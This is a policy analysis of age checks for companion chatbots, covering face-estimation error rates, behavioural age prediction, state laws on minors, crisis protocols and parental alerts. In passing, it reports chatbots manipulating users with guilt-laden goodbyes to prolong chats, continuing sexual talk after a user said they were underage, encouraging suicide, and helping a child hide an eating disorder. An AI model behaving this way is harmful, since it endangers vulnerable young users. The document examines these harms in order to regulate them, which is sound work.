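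With errors that large, operators can't use 18 as the cut-off. They usually set a higher "challenge age", often 25, and ask anyone who appears younger to prove their age another way. The dangerous error is estimating that a minor is 25 or older. For 17-year-olds, the rate of this error ranged from 1.9% with the best algorithm to 52.2% with the worst. For 14-year-olds, the lowest rate was 0.1%.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, but doesn't say which ages that rate covers. If it is the rate for 17-year-olds, the best algorithms had barely improved since August 2025.

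A high challenge age protects minors, but it also means that many young adults have to give more proof of their age. In the August 2025 results, the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-checking company, would have flagged 9% of adults aged 18 to 71 for more proof at a challenge age of 25. It would have flagged 76% of 20-year-olds and 91% of 18-year-olds. The operator of a chatbot popular with students would have to ask most of them for ID, which the face scan was meant to avoid.

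Raising the challenge age lets fewer minors through but challenges more adults. With Yoti's algorithm, raising it from 22 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed from 4.8% to 0.1% and increased the share of adults challenged from 5.3% to 21.6%. The figures for minors are averages that give less weight to younger children, on the assumption that they are less likely to try to pass.

Error rates also differ by sex and region of birth. The same algorithm estimated that 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older, compared with 0.8% of boys. Since eating disorders are more common among girls, an operator that relied on it would more often fail to identify the minors most at risk from dangerous diet advice. An algorithm from another company, Neurotechnology, passed 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Its successor cut the West African rate to 10%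 but still passed 37% of boys born in East Asia.

Age estimates for the same person can also vary from day to day. NIST ran the algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Even with the steadiest algorithms, the error varied by about two years. A teenager who can repeat the scan may eventually get a high enough estimate, so operators should limit the number of attempts. Teenagers can also ask someone older to take the scan for them. NIST did not test whether the software could detect disguises or faked images, so an operator needs separate evidence that its check for a live person works.

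A company's own accuracy figure can look better than NIST's. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for Yoti with 13- to 17-year-olds, but this apparently counts an estimate as a success if it is under 25, not under 18. NIST's figures for girls are clearly worse, perhaps because the photographs and the mix of ages differed.

CaraComp's *Facial Age Estimation* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-recognition software, reports that Meta has agreed in a settlement to a 3% error limit for facial age estimation. Such a limit means little unless it specifies the user's actual age and the estimated age needed to pass, known as the challenge age. Of the 33 algorithms NIST tested, 21 wrongly passed no more than 3% of 14-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, but only four managed this for 17-year-olds.

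Face estimation is less useful for sorting teenagers into narrower age groups. According to Rijo, Ofcom has acknowledged that far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell an adult from a minor.

### Age signals from devices and app stores

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for age signals, the age ranges that devices and app stores pass to apps. The main source of error is probably borrowed devices, such as the tablet Nora's aunt had registered as an adult's.

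Anthropic already uses these signals for its chatbot Claude, which is for adults only. The mobile app blocks anyone whom Apple's or Google's app store has identified as under 18. Anthropic is introducing this check in stages because only some states require app stores to verify ages and share them. Anthropic can't correct an app store's mistake, so an adult who is wrongly blocked has to contact the app store.

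The signal gives the app very little information about the user. But if the law requires app stores to verify ages, the store may have to collect the ID or selfie that the app no longer needs. That is still better for privacy than having every app run its own check, though it leaves Apple and Google with even more information about their customers.

### Predicting age from behaviour and conversation

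Age prediction uses data the operator already has. A classifier combines many weak clues into a score for how likely an account is to belong to a minor. The operator then treats every account above a chosen score as a minor's.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists several clues to a user's age: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has stated. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds the general topics a person talks about. Each clue is weak evidence by itself, because a 40-year-old geometry teacher may discuss the same homework as a pupil, and a parent may share an account with a child.

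OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates, and older research on guessing age from writing avoided the hardest cases. In a widely cited 2006 experiment, Jonathan Schler and colleagues sorted bloggers into teens, twenties and thirties with about 76% accuracy, but they left out everyone aged 18 to 22. A current language model with months of conversations to analyze should do much better, but it still has to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, who may be in the same class and write the same way.

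A teenager can try to get round age prediction by using an adult's account or opening a new one with little history to analyse. OpenAI addresses the second tactic by giving users the safer version when it has incomplete information or isn't confident of their age. This should protect more new teenage users, but it also puts more adults in the wrong group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and resented having to hand over personal data to get out. Their complaints show that these errors happen, but not how often.

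### How a wrongly classified adult can appeal

When OpenAI moves an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens, the account stays open. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. If the check confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

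In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to correct the mistake. But according to its current help page, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, while for others the option depends on the account. A bug in the mobile apps also shows the option to some people who can't use it.

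A mistake has worse consequences for a Claude user. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. The notification email links to an age check by Yoti, and Anthropic restores the account if the user passes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that people who think the company wrongly banned them can also use an appeal form, but they have to log in to the banned account to reach it.

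Character.AI announced its age-assurance system in October 2025, on the same day it announced restrictions on open-ended chat for minors (Nolan, 2025). The system analyses login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Users who need a further check can send ID to Persona, which keeps it for a week. Character.AI never has direct access to the ID, and it expected to settle most cases without one. After the bankruptcy sale, the new owner will decide whether to keep this arrangement.

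Google and Meta developed their systems largely for video and social media. *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Google's YouTube has been cracking down on accounts without a verified age since 2025. YouTube introduced age estimation in the United States that year, using clues such as a person's searches and the videos they watched, and let adults appeal with an ID, a credit card or a selfie. Meta has said that its clues include the ages people mention in birthday messages. Instagram has let users prove their age with an ID or a video selfie that Yoti analyses. A companion app with no social network has fewer clues of this kind, but it can draw on conversations that are far more intimate.

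### Ten million users

Even an accurate classifier can wrongly flag many adults. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10% of whom are minors, and its classifier catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would catch 900,000 minors and miss 100,000. It would also flag 450,000 adults, a third of everyone flagged, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

The operator can lower the score at which it flags an account, which flags more minors and more adults, or raise it, which flags fewer of both. The table shows how this might work for the same 10 million users, assuming that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

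| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 167,000 (1.9%) | 17% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 450,000 (5%) | 33% |
| 95% | 50,000 | 900,000 (10%) | 49% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2.5 million (27%) | 71% |

The larger the share of minors a classifier already finds, the more adults it must wrongly flag to find another. Raising that share from 90% to 95% means flagging nine more adults for each additional minor found, and raising it from 95% to 99% means flagging about 39. Only a better classifier or more information about the users can reduce both missed minors and wrongly flagged adults at once.

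The share of minors on the app matters too. If only 2% of the 10 million users were minors, the classifier that catches 90% of minors and flags 5% of adults would flag 180,000 minors and 490,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be adults. An accuracy figure from an app with many teenage users is therefore a poor guide to how many adults the same classifier would wrongly flag on a business assistant.

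An operator can accept wrongly flagging more adults if the consequences for them are mild. OpenAI can reasonably flag accounts on fairly weak evidence, because an adult placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can still use it for most things. Anthropic disables flagged accounts, so it has more reason to wait for stronger evidence, even though it then misses more minors.

Appeals correct only some of the errors. The adults whom a classifier mistakes for teenagers are probably often 18 to 22, and a face scan with a challenge age of 25 can't clear most people that young, so they will need to show ID. Minors can appeal too. If all 900,000 flagged minors took a face scan that wrongly passed 2% of them, 18,000 would get the adult version back and have a record that they had verified their age.

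### The privacy objection

Critics of age checks argue that protecting a minority of users shouldn't require everyone else to identify themselves. In the example above, requiring ID from every user would affect all 9 million adults. If the operator predicted ages first and asked for proof only from adults who disputed their predicted age, at most 450,000 would have to provide it. ITIF opposes mandatory age checks for all users but accepts that AI age estimation protects privacy better than ID checks do.

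Companies can collect more data than the method needs. Hanaoka and colleagues note that software can estimate an age from a face without storing the photo, yet Persona may keep a selfie for up to a week. Matching a face to an ID is more intrusive because it is a form of face recognition. Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy allows the collection of "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data, according to Biometric Update. If facial data is stolen, a person can't change their face as they would a password.

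Data from age checks can leak, even when an outside company handles the checks. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to predict their age can stop it by verifying their age with Persona. This means giving a selfie or an ID to another company, so many people would reasonably prefer the prediction.

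### A child flag set by parents

ITIF proposes that Congress require device operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag". A parent could switch it on when setting up a device or later in its settings. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor, and those with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. A chatbot could instead switch to its version for minors.

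California's signal sorts everyone into age brackets, whereas ITIF's flag would mark only children whose parents choose to use it. Adults would not have to do anything, and the operator would need no new data about them. The flag would wrongly mark very few adults, mainly those using a child's device.

The flag's weakness is that it depends on parents to set it. Juliana Peralta's mother thought her daughter was texting friends, so she had no particular reason to look for a setting that would protect Juliana from chatbots. Children whose parents are absent, overworked or bad with technology would be the least likely to have the flag, and some of them are probably the most likely to confide in a chatbot. The flag also reveals that the user is a child to every website that checks for it, including websites run by people who would misuse that information.

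The flag would work better alongside age prediction than as a replacement for it. If parents set it for 60% of the minors in the example, the operator could identify those 600,000 without analysing anything. It could then use the cautious setting in the first row of the table for everyone else, catching 80% of the remaining 400,000 minors. It would miss 80,000 minors and wrongly classify 167,000 adults as minors, compared with 100,000 and 450,000 with the classifier alone at the 90% setting. The real gain would probably be smaller, because teenagers whose parents don't set the flag may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

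## What an operator must do for a user it treats as a minor

An operator that has identified a minor can block them or give them a restricted version of the chatbot. Connecticut's act allows either, because it bans operators only from serving minors without safeguards. California's Adam's Law exempts operators that block minors from its requirements for risk assessments, audits, default settings and a special crisis protocol for children, but they must still determine their users' ages and publish a description of how they do so.

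### Shutting minors out

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, as Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to the Australian regulator eSafety.

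It is unclear how many of them stopped chatting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the age limits as weakly enforced and notes anecdotal signs on TikTok that young people were still getting in with false ages. A 15-year-old who gets in this way is worse off in one respect, because the app now treats her as an adult.

Losing a companion chatbot can be dangerous. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quoted an expert who told parents that the weeks around the ban "could be a vulnerable time". Sewell Setzer had become despondent when his mother took away his phone, which she later attributed to withdrawal and grief.

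*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew a companion, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 of them, the researchers ran classifiers over 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut off part of the relationship, or when the company gave users no practical help with the transition.

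These results are weak evidence about teenagers in particular, because they are averages and only nine of the 30 changes were aimed at minors or another vulnerable group. Upset people may also post more. The ban was meant to make teenagers better off, but two weeks of posts can't show whether those who lost their companions were better off a year later.

Some of the young Reddit users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor. They wanted time to adjust and somewhere else to go. An experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that people felt less loss when warned that a chatbot would disappear, so Character.AI's four weeks' notice was probably better than an overnight ban. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok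 and Pataranutaporn (2026) go further and propose companions with a built-in lifespan, so that users know from the start that the relationship will end.

Other bans are narrower. Meta said it would block teenagers from its AI characters until it had a revised version, but still let them use its general assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The British government plans to let teenagers use mainstream chatbots and require age checks only for sexually explicit features, according to the law firm CMS. These narrower limits seem sensible. Making a romantic role-play app safe for a 14-year-old would remove most of what it offers, but a teenager shut out of a general assistant also loses homework help and has a stronger reason to lie about her age.

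### What a restricted version must include

The table compares Connecticut's main rules for minors with those in Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and in Adam's Law.

| | Connecticut, from January 2027 | Oregon, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Permanent or at least hourly, if users could mistake it for a person | At least every three hours | Periodic, in language suited to a child |
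| Reminder to take a break | None | At least every three hours | "Usage reminders", with no set interval |
| Romance | No romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction | No simulated romantic interest or sexual innuendo | No expressed or simulated romantic interest |
| When the user wants to leave | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | The same, and no other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy | No discouraging breaks |
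| Parental tools | Screen time and account settings | None | Default settings that only a parent can change |

Notices that the chatbot is an AI probably do little for teenagers who already know that and are attached to it anyway.

A more basic problem with break reminders is that a girl who chats for two hours every night will never see one that appears after three. Gluck adds that California's 2025 law, which also set a three-hour interval, did not specify how long a pause must be to restart the clock. Evidence from social media suggests that even frequent prompts have little effect. According to internal TikTok documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, a prompt after 60 minutes, which teenagers could dismiss by entering a passcode, reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A limit that ends the session should work better than a reminder, at least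 on TikTok.

### Romance and goodbyes

An operator can't rely on the persona to change its behaviour when a user mentions their age. One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study reported that a character kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. The operator's software therefore needs to use the account's age category to remove romantic personas, rewrite the model's instructions and filter its replies.

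Oregon's ban on romance appears in a list of statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. An operator could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that says "I'm only an AI, but I love you." Connecticut and California do not limit their rules this way.

Connecticut's rule on manipulation has a different weakness: it covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". An operator could say it never intended its chatbot's clingy goodbyes and the model learned them from romantic fiction. Oregon's rule on simulated distress when a user says goodbye doesn't depend on intent.

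Both states' rules also focus on guilt and loneliness. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people kept chatting longest when the chatbot's goodbye hinted that it had one more thing to say. Oregon's rule on goodbyes doesn't clearly cover that hint. Connecticut's rule might, because it also bans statements "designed to discourage" a minor from taking a break. California's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it too.

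California goes furthest overall and restricts most of what makes a chatbot a companion. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or praising the child excessively.

### Parental tools and California's default settings

Connecticut's act doesn't specify whose choice prevails when a minor and a parent disagree about the screen-time and account tools, or what the default settings must be.

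Under California's law, from 1 July 2027, a chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications unless a parent changes the settings. It must end a continuous session after one hour and stop after two hours of chatting in a day. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to block access altogether. If no parent links an account, the default settings remain in place.

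Default settings matter because few parents use parental controls. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told senators in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's, out of roughly 20 million American teenage users. If parental controls on chatbots had the same 2% uptake, a safeguard that parents had to switch on would miss about 98% of teenage users.

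Researchers have found that chatbots agree with users more when given a profile of them, and the memory rule addresses this cause of harm. The rule has two exceptions. A chatbot can keep information it needs for the child's safety, such as a boy's mention of suicide. Users aged 16 and 17 can also return to old conversations, as long as the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

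The time limits are less strict than they look. The daily limit covers all of one operator's chatbots but no other operator's, so a teenager who reaches it can open a rival's app. Two hours a day still adds up to 730 hours a year, though *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that some teenagers have used Character.AI for as long as seven hours a day. The law makes no explicit exception for a user in crisis when the hour runs out. An operator should make sure its software doesn't answer a suicidal message with a notice that time is up.

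Parents can also see too little. According to eSafety, Character.AI's parental tool reports a child's activity and time spent. This information would not reveal a dangerous reply. *What Parents Can See* (2026) describes a case from a parenting forum in which a parent found encouragement towards suicide in their daughter's chat history. This case supports letting parents read everything, but a teenager who knows her parents can read her chats may stop writing about anything serious.

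### California's six-month gap

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, was the state's first companion chatbot law. It requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to tell the user they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Adam's Law deletes all three of these requirements.

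According to the text on GovBuddy, the deletion has no delayed date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The replacement duties begin on 1 July. For the six months in between, California's companion laws would contain no special duties for the content or design of chatbots that minors use. There would be no gap if another 2026 bill amending the same section, such as SB 300, had become law and took precedence.

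The section on determining users' ages also has no delayed effective date, so operators would apparently have to find out in January which users are children, six months before having to treat them differently. Nora's phone could signal to her companion app that she is 15 without triggering any of the old safeguards.

The practical effect is probably small. SB 243 still requires a crisis protocol for users of all ages and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and operators have little reason to remove reminders they have already built. But a family whose child was harmed in March 2027 could not sue under the deleted provisions.

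### Detecting a crisis

A crisis protocol starts with detection. Connecticut requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect statements "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. Oregon's law covers suicidal or self-harm ideation and intent, and does not use the word "clearly".

Connecticut's wording covers the cases chatbots already handle best. In tests with simulated users, models did much worse when a teenager hinted at suicide or when warning signs appeared one at a time. An operator could meet the Connecticut standard even if its chatbot missed the warning when a boy said he had given away his guitar because he wouldn't need it.

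Looking for hints produces more false alarms. Suppose a million minors use a chatbot in a week, and 0.15% of them, the share OpenAI reported for all its users, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that caught 90% of those 1,500 users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 1,350 minors correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Those mistakes are acceptable if a flag leads to a kind question and a helpline number, but not if it leads to a message telling a parent that their child may be suicidal. An operator therefore needs a second check before it sends such a message.

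### Referral and further intervention

Once the chatbot detects a crisis, it must refer the user to help. Connecticut and Oregon both name the 988 lifeline, and Oregon lets operators refer users under 25 to a youthline, where other young people answer. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm, according to their answers to questions eSafety sent in October 2025.

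A referral helps only if the user follows it. In the interviews with adults mentioned earlier, none reported using a crisis line after a chatbot suggested one. But how an app makes the referral seems to matter. In a 2019 trial on Koko, a peer-support app, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested a short automated exchange that asked people in distress what put them off crisis services and responded to their worries. Those who received it were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service than those who received only the usual referral. An operator could copy that exchange fairly cheaply.

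Oregon will require operators to publish how many referrals they give each year. A chatbot could raise that count by repeating the same phone number in every reply.

If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, Connecticut requires another referral, this time in line with "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon requires "additional intervention" based on the same practices. As Gluck points out, Oregon's law doesn't define this intervention, so operators can't tell whether they must do more than provide resources.

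A clinician would ask directly about suicidal intent, then help the person write a safety plan listing warning signs, ways to cope and people to call. A chatbot could do some of this, but Connecticut restricts offering minors "crisis intervention" as a mental health service. An operator there can safely have the chatbot ask whether the user is in danger now and who is nearby. Having it help write a full safety plan is legally riskier, unless the product meets the act's conditions for mental health tools.

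California legislators have considered a more forceful step, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). As the bill stood in April, a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others would trigger a warning and the 988 number. A second such statement within 72 hours would stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the conversation and decided what to do.

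The pause would end exchanges like those described in the lawsuits, in which a chatbot mentions a helpline and then continues the conversation. It would also bring in a person, who can notice things a classifier misses. But the first warning would tell the user that another such statement will stop the conversation, which gives a lonely teenager a reason not to make one. If he makes one anyway at two in the morning, then until a moderator is free he loses the only thing he was talking to. A better version would keep a limited chatbot running during the pause that could only stay with the user and help him reach someone.

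### Telling a parent

Adam's Law also requires the operator to respond to a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm in at least one of two ways. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or another helpline. It may not notify the parent if the alert risks serious harm to the child.

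Some companies already send alerts. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said a small team of trained reviewers would look at conversations its systems had flagged. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would contact the linked parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent had opted out. Parents could also set quiet hours and switch off the chatbot's memory, but could not read their child's chats.

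The case for alerting parents is strong when a teenager may be about to die. Several of the parents who sued did not know anything was wrong. Unlike a chatbot, a parent in the house can sit with the child, remove dangerous objects and drive to a hospital.

The first problem with alerts is false alarms. Software that scans pupils' school accounts gives some idea of how common they might be. A 2025 Associated Press investigation reported that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be nothing of concern. Having a person review each case before an alert is sent should reduce that share, though reviewers need to work quickly.

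The greater danger is to teenagers whose parents are a threat to them. A girl whose stepfather hits her could be punished for what she told the chatbot, and a gay teenager could be thrown out of the house. California's exception protects them only if the operator knows about the risk. The operator often could know, because a teenager who confides suicidal thoughts may well have described what is happening at home. Before sending an alert, the operator should check the conversation for signs of abuse or fear of a parent, and use the helpline option if it finds any.

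A later section of the law weakens this protection. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, and has not already sent an alert, it must notify a parent "if practicable". That duty has no exception for a dangerous home. An operator could argue that an alert likely to get a child hurt isn't practicable, but the legislature should have repeated the exception.

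Alerts can also discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot. California requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. The warning is fair, but some children will then hide how they feel or open an unlinked account. That could be serious for those who have told nobody else. The best compromise is probably to reserve alerts for imminent danger, have a person check them, and tell the parent that the child needs help without sending the conversation. Letting a teenager choose another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help those who can't safely turn to a parent.

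### Disordered eating and drugs

Most of these protocols would do nothing for a child who has stopped eating or who drinks every night. California's risk assessment partly fills this gap. An operator that admits children must look for reasonably foreseeable physical harm, which should include harm from starvation and overdose, and take reasonable measures against it.

Disordered eating and substance use need different responses from suicide risk, so an operator can't just add more words to its suicide classifier. Someone who has taken a dangerous mixture of drugs needs an ambulance or a poison centre before a counsellor. Disordered eating usually develops over weeks, so the chatbot has to detect a pattern and steer the user towards a doctor. That requires some memory, which California's exception for safety information seems to allow.

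The argument for involving parents is also different for eating disorders. Secrecy helps these disorders persist, and one parent in *What Parents Can See* reported that a chatbot had given their child ways to hide one. The leading treatment for adolescents with anorexia puts parents in charge of meals at first, so it can't begin until they know. Yet California's duty to alert a parent covers only suicide and self-harm. An operator could encourage the teenager to tell a parent and offer to help her word the first sentence. This would respect her privacy more than an alert and would still be useful if she had only begun to skip meals.

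## What "industry standards" for content safeguards could mean

Section 6 of Connecticut's act requires an operator's measures against self-harm, disordered eating and substance use to "meet or exceed industry standards". The act does not define the phrase, and no standards body appears to have published rules on what a companion chatbot may tell a 14-year-old about skipping meals.

### How the phrase entered the bill

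Legislators added the phrase "industry standards" to the bill late. The committee version of 2 April 2026 was much stricter (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). It barred operators from providing a companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" encouraging the listed harms. Because the test was what the chatbot could do, an operator with excellent filters would still have broken the law if an occasional failure was foreseeable. A language model can produce almost any text with some small probability, so the ban would have covered practically every chatbot on the market.

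Amendment 4261, another Connecticut General Assembly (2026) text, based compliance on the operator's effort instead. It required "reasonable measures to prevent" the harms, and it applied only if the operator knew or had reason to believe the user was a minor. Families could still sue for damages, as under the committee version.

In amendment 4418, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) replaced "reasonable measures" with measures "that meet or exceed industry standards". The same amendment removed families' right to sue and left enforcement of section 6 to the attorney general. The General Assembly's bill history lists 4418 as the amendment the Senate adopted and 4261 as one that a member filed. If 4261 came first, as its lower number suggests, the changes between the two look like a compromise, but neither text shows who asked for the "industry standards" wording or why.

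The Senate passed the amended bill on 21 April and the House followed on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act Concerning Online Safety (Substitute Senate Bill No. 5)* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a client alert dated 7 May, does not reflect the amendments. It quotes the "capable of" test as if it had passed, says that parents can sue under the bill, and warns that the bill "may function as a ban" on chatbots for minors. That was a fair reading of the committee version, but it is wrong about the act that Governor Lamont signed.

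The summary at the top of the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) still reflects the old text, describing a ban on companions "capable of certain actions", while the detailed analysis further down gives the new wording. An operator that relied on the summary might block every minor in Connecticut even though the law doesn't require it.

### Four readings

A Connecticut statute requires judges to start with an act's text and its relationship to other laws, and to consult the drafting history only if the meaning remains unclear. The phrase "industry standards" is unclear enough that the drafting history will probably matter.

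In ordinary speech, an industry standard is what most companies in a business do. This is the most natural reading, but the standard it sets depends on which companies count. In tests by Liao and colleagues, general assistants referred suicidal users to crisis help far more often than Character.AI and Replika did. If the industry means companion apps alone, the standard is low. The act's definition of a companion seems to include general assistants, which supports counting them too and setting a higher standard.

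A court probably wouldn't read "industry standards" as requiring operators to exclude minors, because section 6 lets them serve minors if they take measures to prevent certain replies. An attorney general could still argue that common practice sets the standard and that the best-known companion apps now exclude minors. Replika and Nomi admit only adults, and Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors.

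A best-practice reading would require every operator to match the most careful company's safeguards. This would protect minors better, but it fits the text poorly, because "meet or exceed" implies a level that some operators surpass, and no operator surpasses the most careful one by much. This reading would also let one rich company's spending set the legal minimum for a five-person start-up.

Engineers use "standard" to mean a document published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, section 15 of the same act, on labelling AI-generated media, requires methods that include a named standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Section 6, by contrast, names no document, so it probably doesn't depend on one, although an operator could still use a published standard as evidence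 that its measures were adequate.

The last possible reading is that experts decide what a reasonable operator would do. Its main weakness is that it comes closest to the "reasonable measures" of amendment 4261, words the Connecticut General Assembly dropped. The legislature kept "reasonable measures" in section 5, for stopping a chatbot from claiming to be human, and used "evidence-based methods" and "clinical best practices" for the crisis protocol. Courts usually presume that different words in one act have different meanings, which counts against reading "industry standards" in section 6 as either "reasonable measures" or "clinical best practices".

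Industry practices may also vary too much to amount to a standard. Connecticut courts generally require a party relying on a statutory exception to prove that it applies. The word "unless" makes the safeguards look like an exception to a ban, so an operator that couldn't show what the standard was might lose. If a court instead required the attorney general to prove that the safeguards fell short, the lack of a clear standard would help the operator.

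### The tugboats without radios

American courts have dealt with a similar question since at least 1932, when Judge Learned Hand decided *The T.J. Hooper*. Four years earlier, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners pointed out that most of their competitors didn't supply receivers either.

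Hand held them liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and could have saved the barges. He also noted that tug owners had no settled custom, since only some tugs carried radios. His statement about custom was therefore broader than the case required, but later courts adopted it, and it is now the usual rule in negligence cases.

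Under this rule, a chatbot operator can't excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lack it too. But Hand was working out what judges should require where no statute set the level of care. A legislature can choose a different test, and Connecticut's seems to have done so. It had a draft that used "reasonable", the usual word in negligence law, and adopted one that refers to the industry instead. An operator's lawyers will argue that this displaces *The T.J. Hooper* for claims under section 6. A family suing for negligence could still rely on the case, because section 6 doesn't replace the ordinary law of negligence.

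The attorney general can answer that the act refers to the industry's standards, not its usual practice. If operators publicly promise not to encourage eating disorders in teenagers and most of their chatbots do it anyway, the promise is a better candidate for the standard than the chatbots' behavior. On this reading, the industry helps set the standard but can't lower it by breaking its own rules. This seems the most sensible reading because it gives effect to the word "industry" and avoids the strange result that a law to protect children would allow whatever most chatbots do.

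### Company policies for minors

If public commitments count, the attorney general would probably start with the largest companies' policies. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its published rules for model behaviour. Under these principles, its models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline support, and take extra care with self-harm, disordered eating and dangerous substances. The principles don't set an acceptable failure rate.

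Meta took a different approach in August 2025, when it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. The announcement did not mention drugs. A chatbot that avoids these subjects will answer the same 15-year-old quite differently from one that discusses them carefully. An industry standard drawn from both companies could require only what they share, roughly that a chatbot must not encourage the harm and should point the teenager towards help.

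Company policies are easy to find, and a company can't easily disown its own. But a company can change its policy quickly, and a start-up can fairly object that it never agreed to OpenAI's. These policies also describe how the model should behave more than how well the filters around it must work, whereas section 6 regulates the operator's measures.

### Advice from campaigners, psychologists and paediatricians

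In April 2025, Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. An operator can easily show whether it complies with that recommendation. But reading section 6 to require this would restore something close to the ban in the committee version, which the legislature abandoned.

In a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association asked developers to protect adolescents differently from adults, limit their exposure to harmful content and keep simulated relationships within healthy boundaries. The advice is sound, but two operators could build very different products and both claim to follow it.

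The American Academy of Pediatrics' advice against dieting in adolescence is more useful, because an operator could turn it into a rule that its chatbot never writes a weight-loss plan for a minor, then count how often the chatbot breaks that rule. But the academy wrote the advice for doctors, and chatbot operators would have to adopt it before anyone could call it their industry's standard.

### Published standards for design and age checks

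In a March letter to Connecticut's legislators, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, recommended ISO/IEC 25389, a standard published in 2025 (CCIA, 2026). CCIA described it as the first standard for safety across online consumer services. The standard grew out of a framework by the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies, and sets out commitments on safety by design, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency.

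An assessor can check whether a company has such processes, but a company could have a safety team, a governance policy and an annual review and still run a chatbot that praises a girl for fasting. A company could also follow IEEE 2089, an engineering standard for designing digital services that children use, and still run such a chatbot. ISO/IEC 27566, the age-assurance standard that Colorado's draft rules mention, helps operators identify minors but does not cover what the chatbot tells them.

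### Benchmarks

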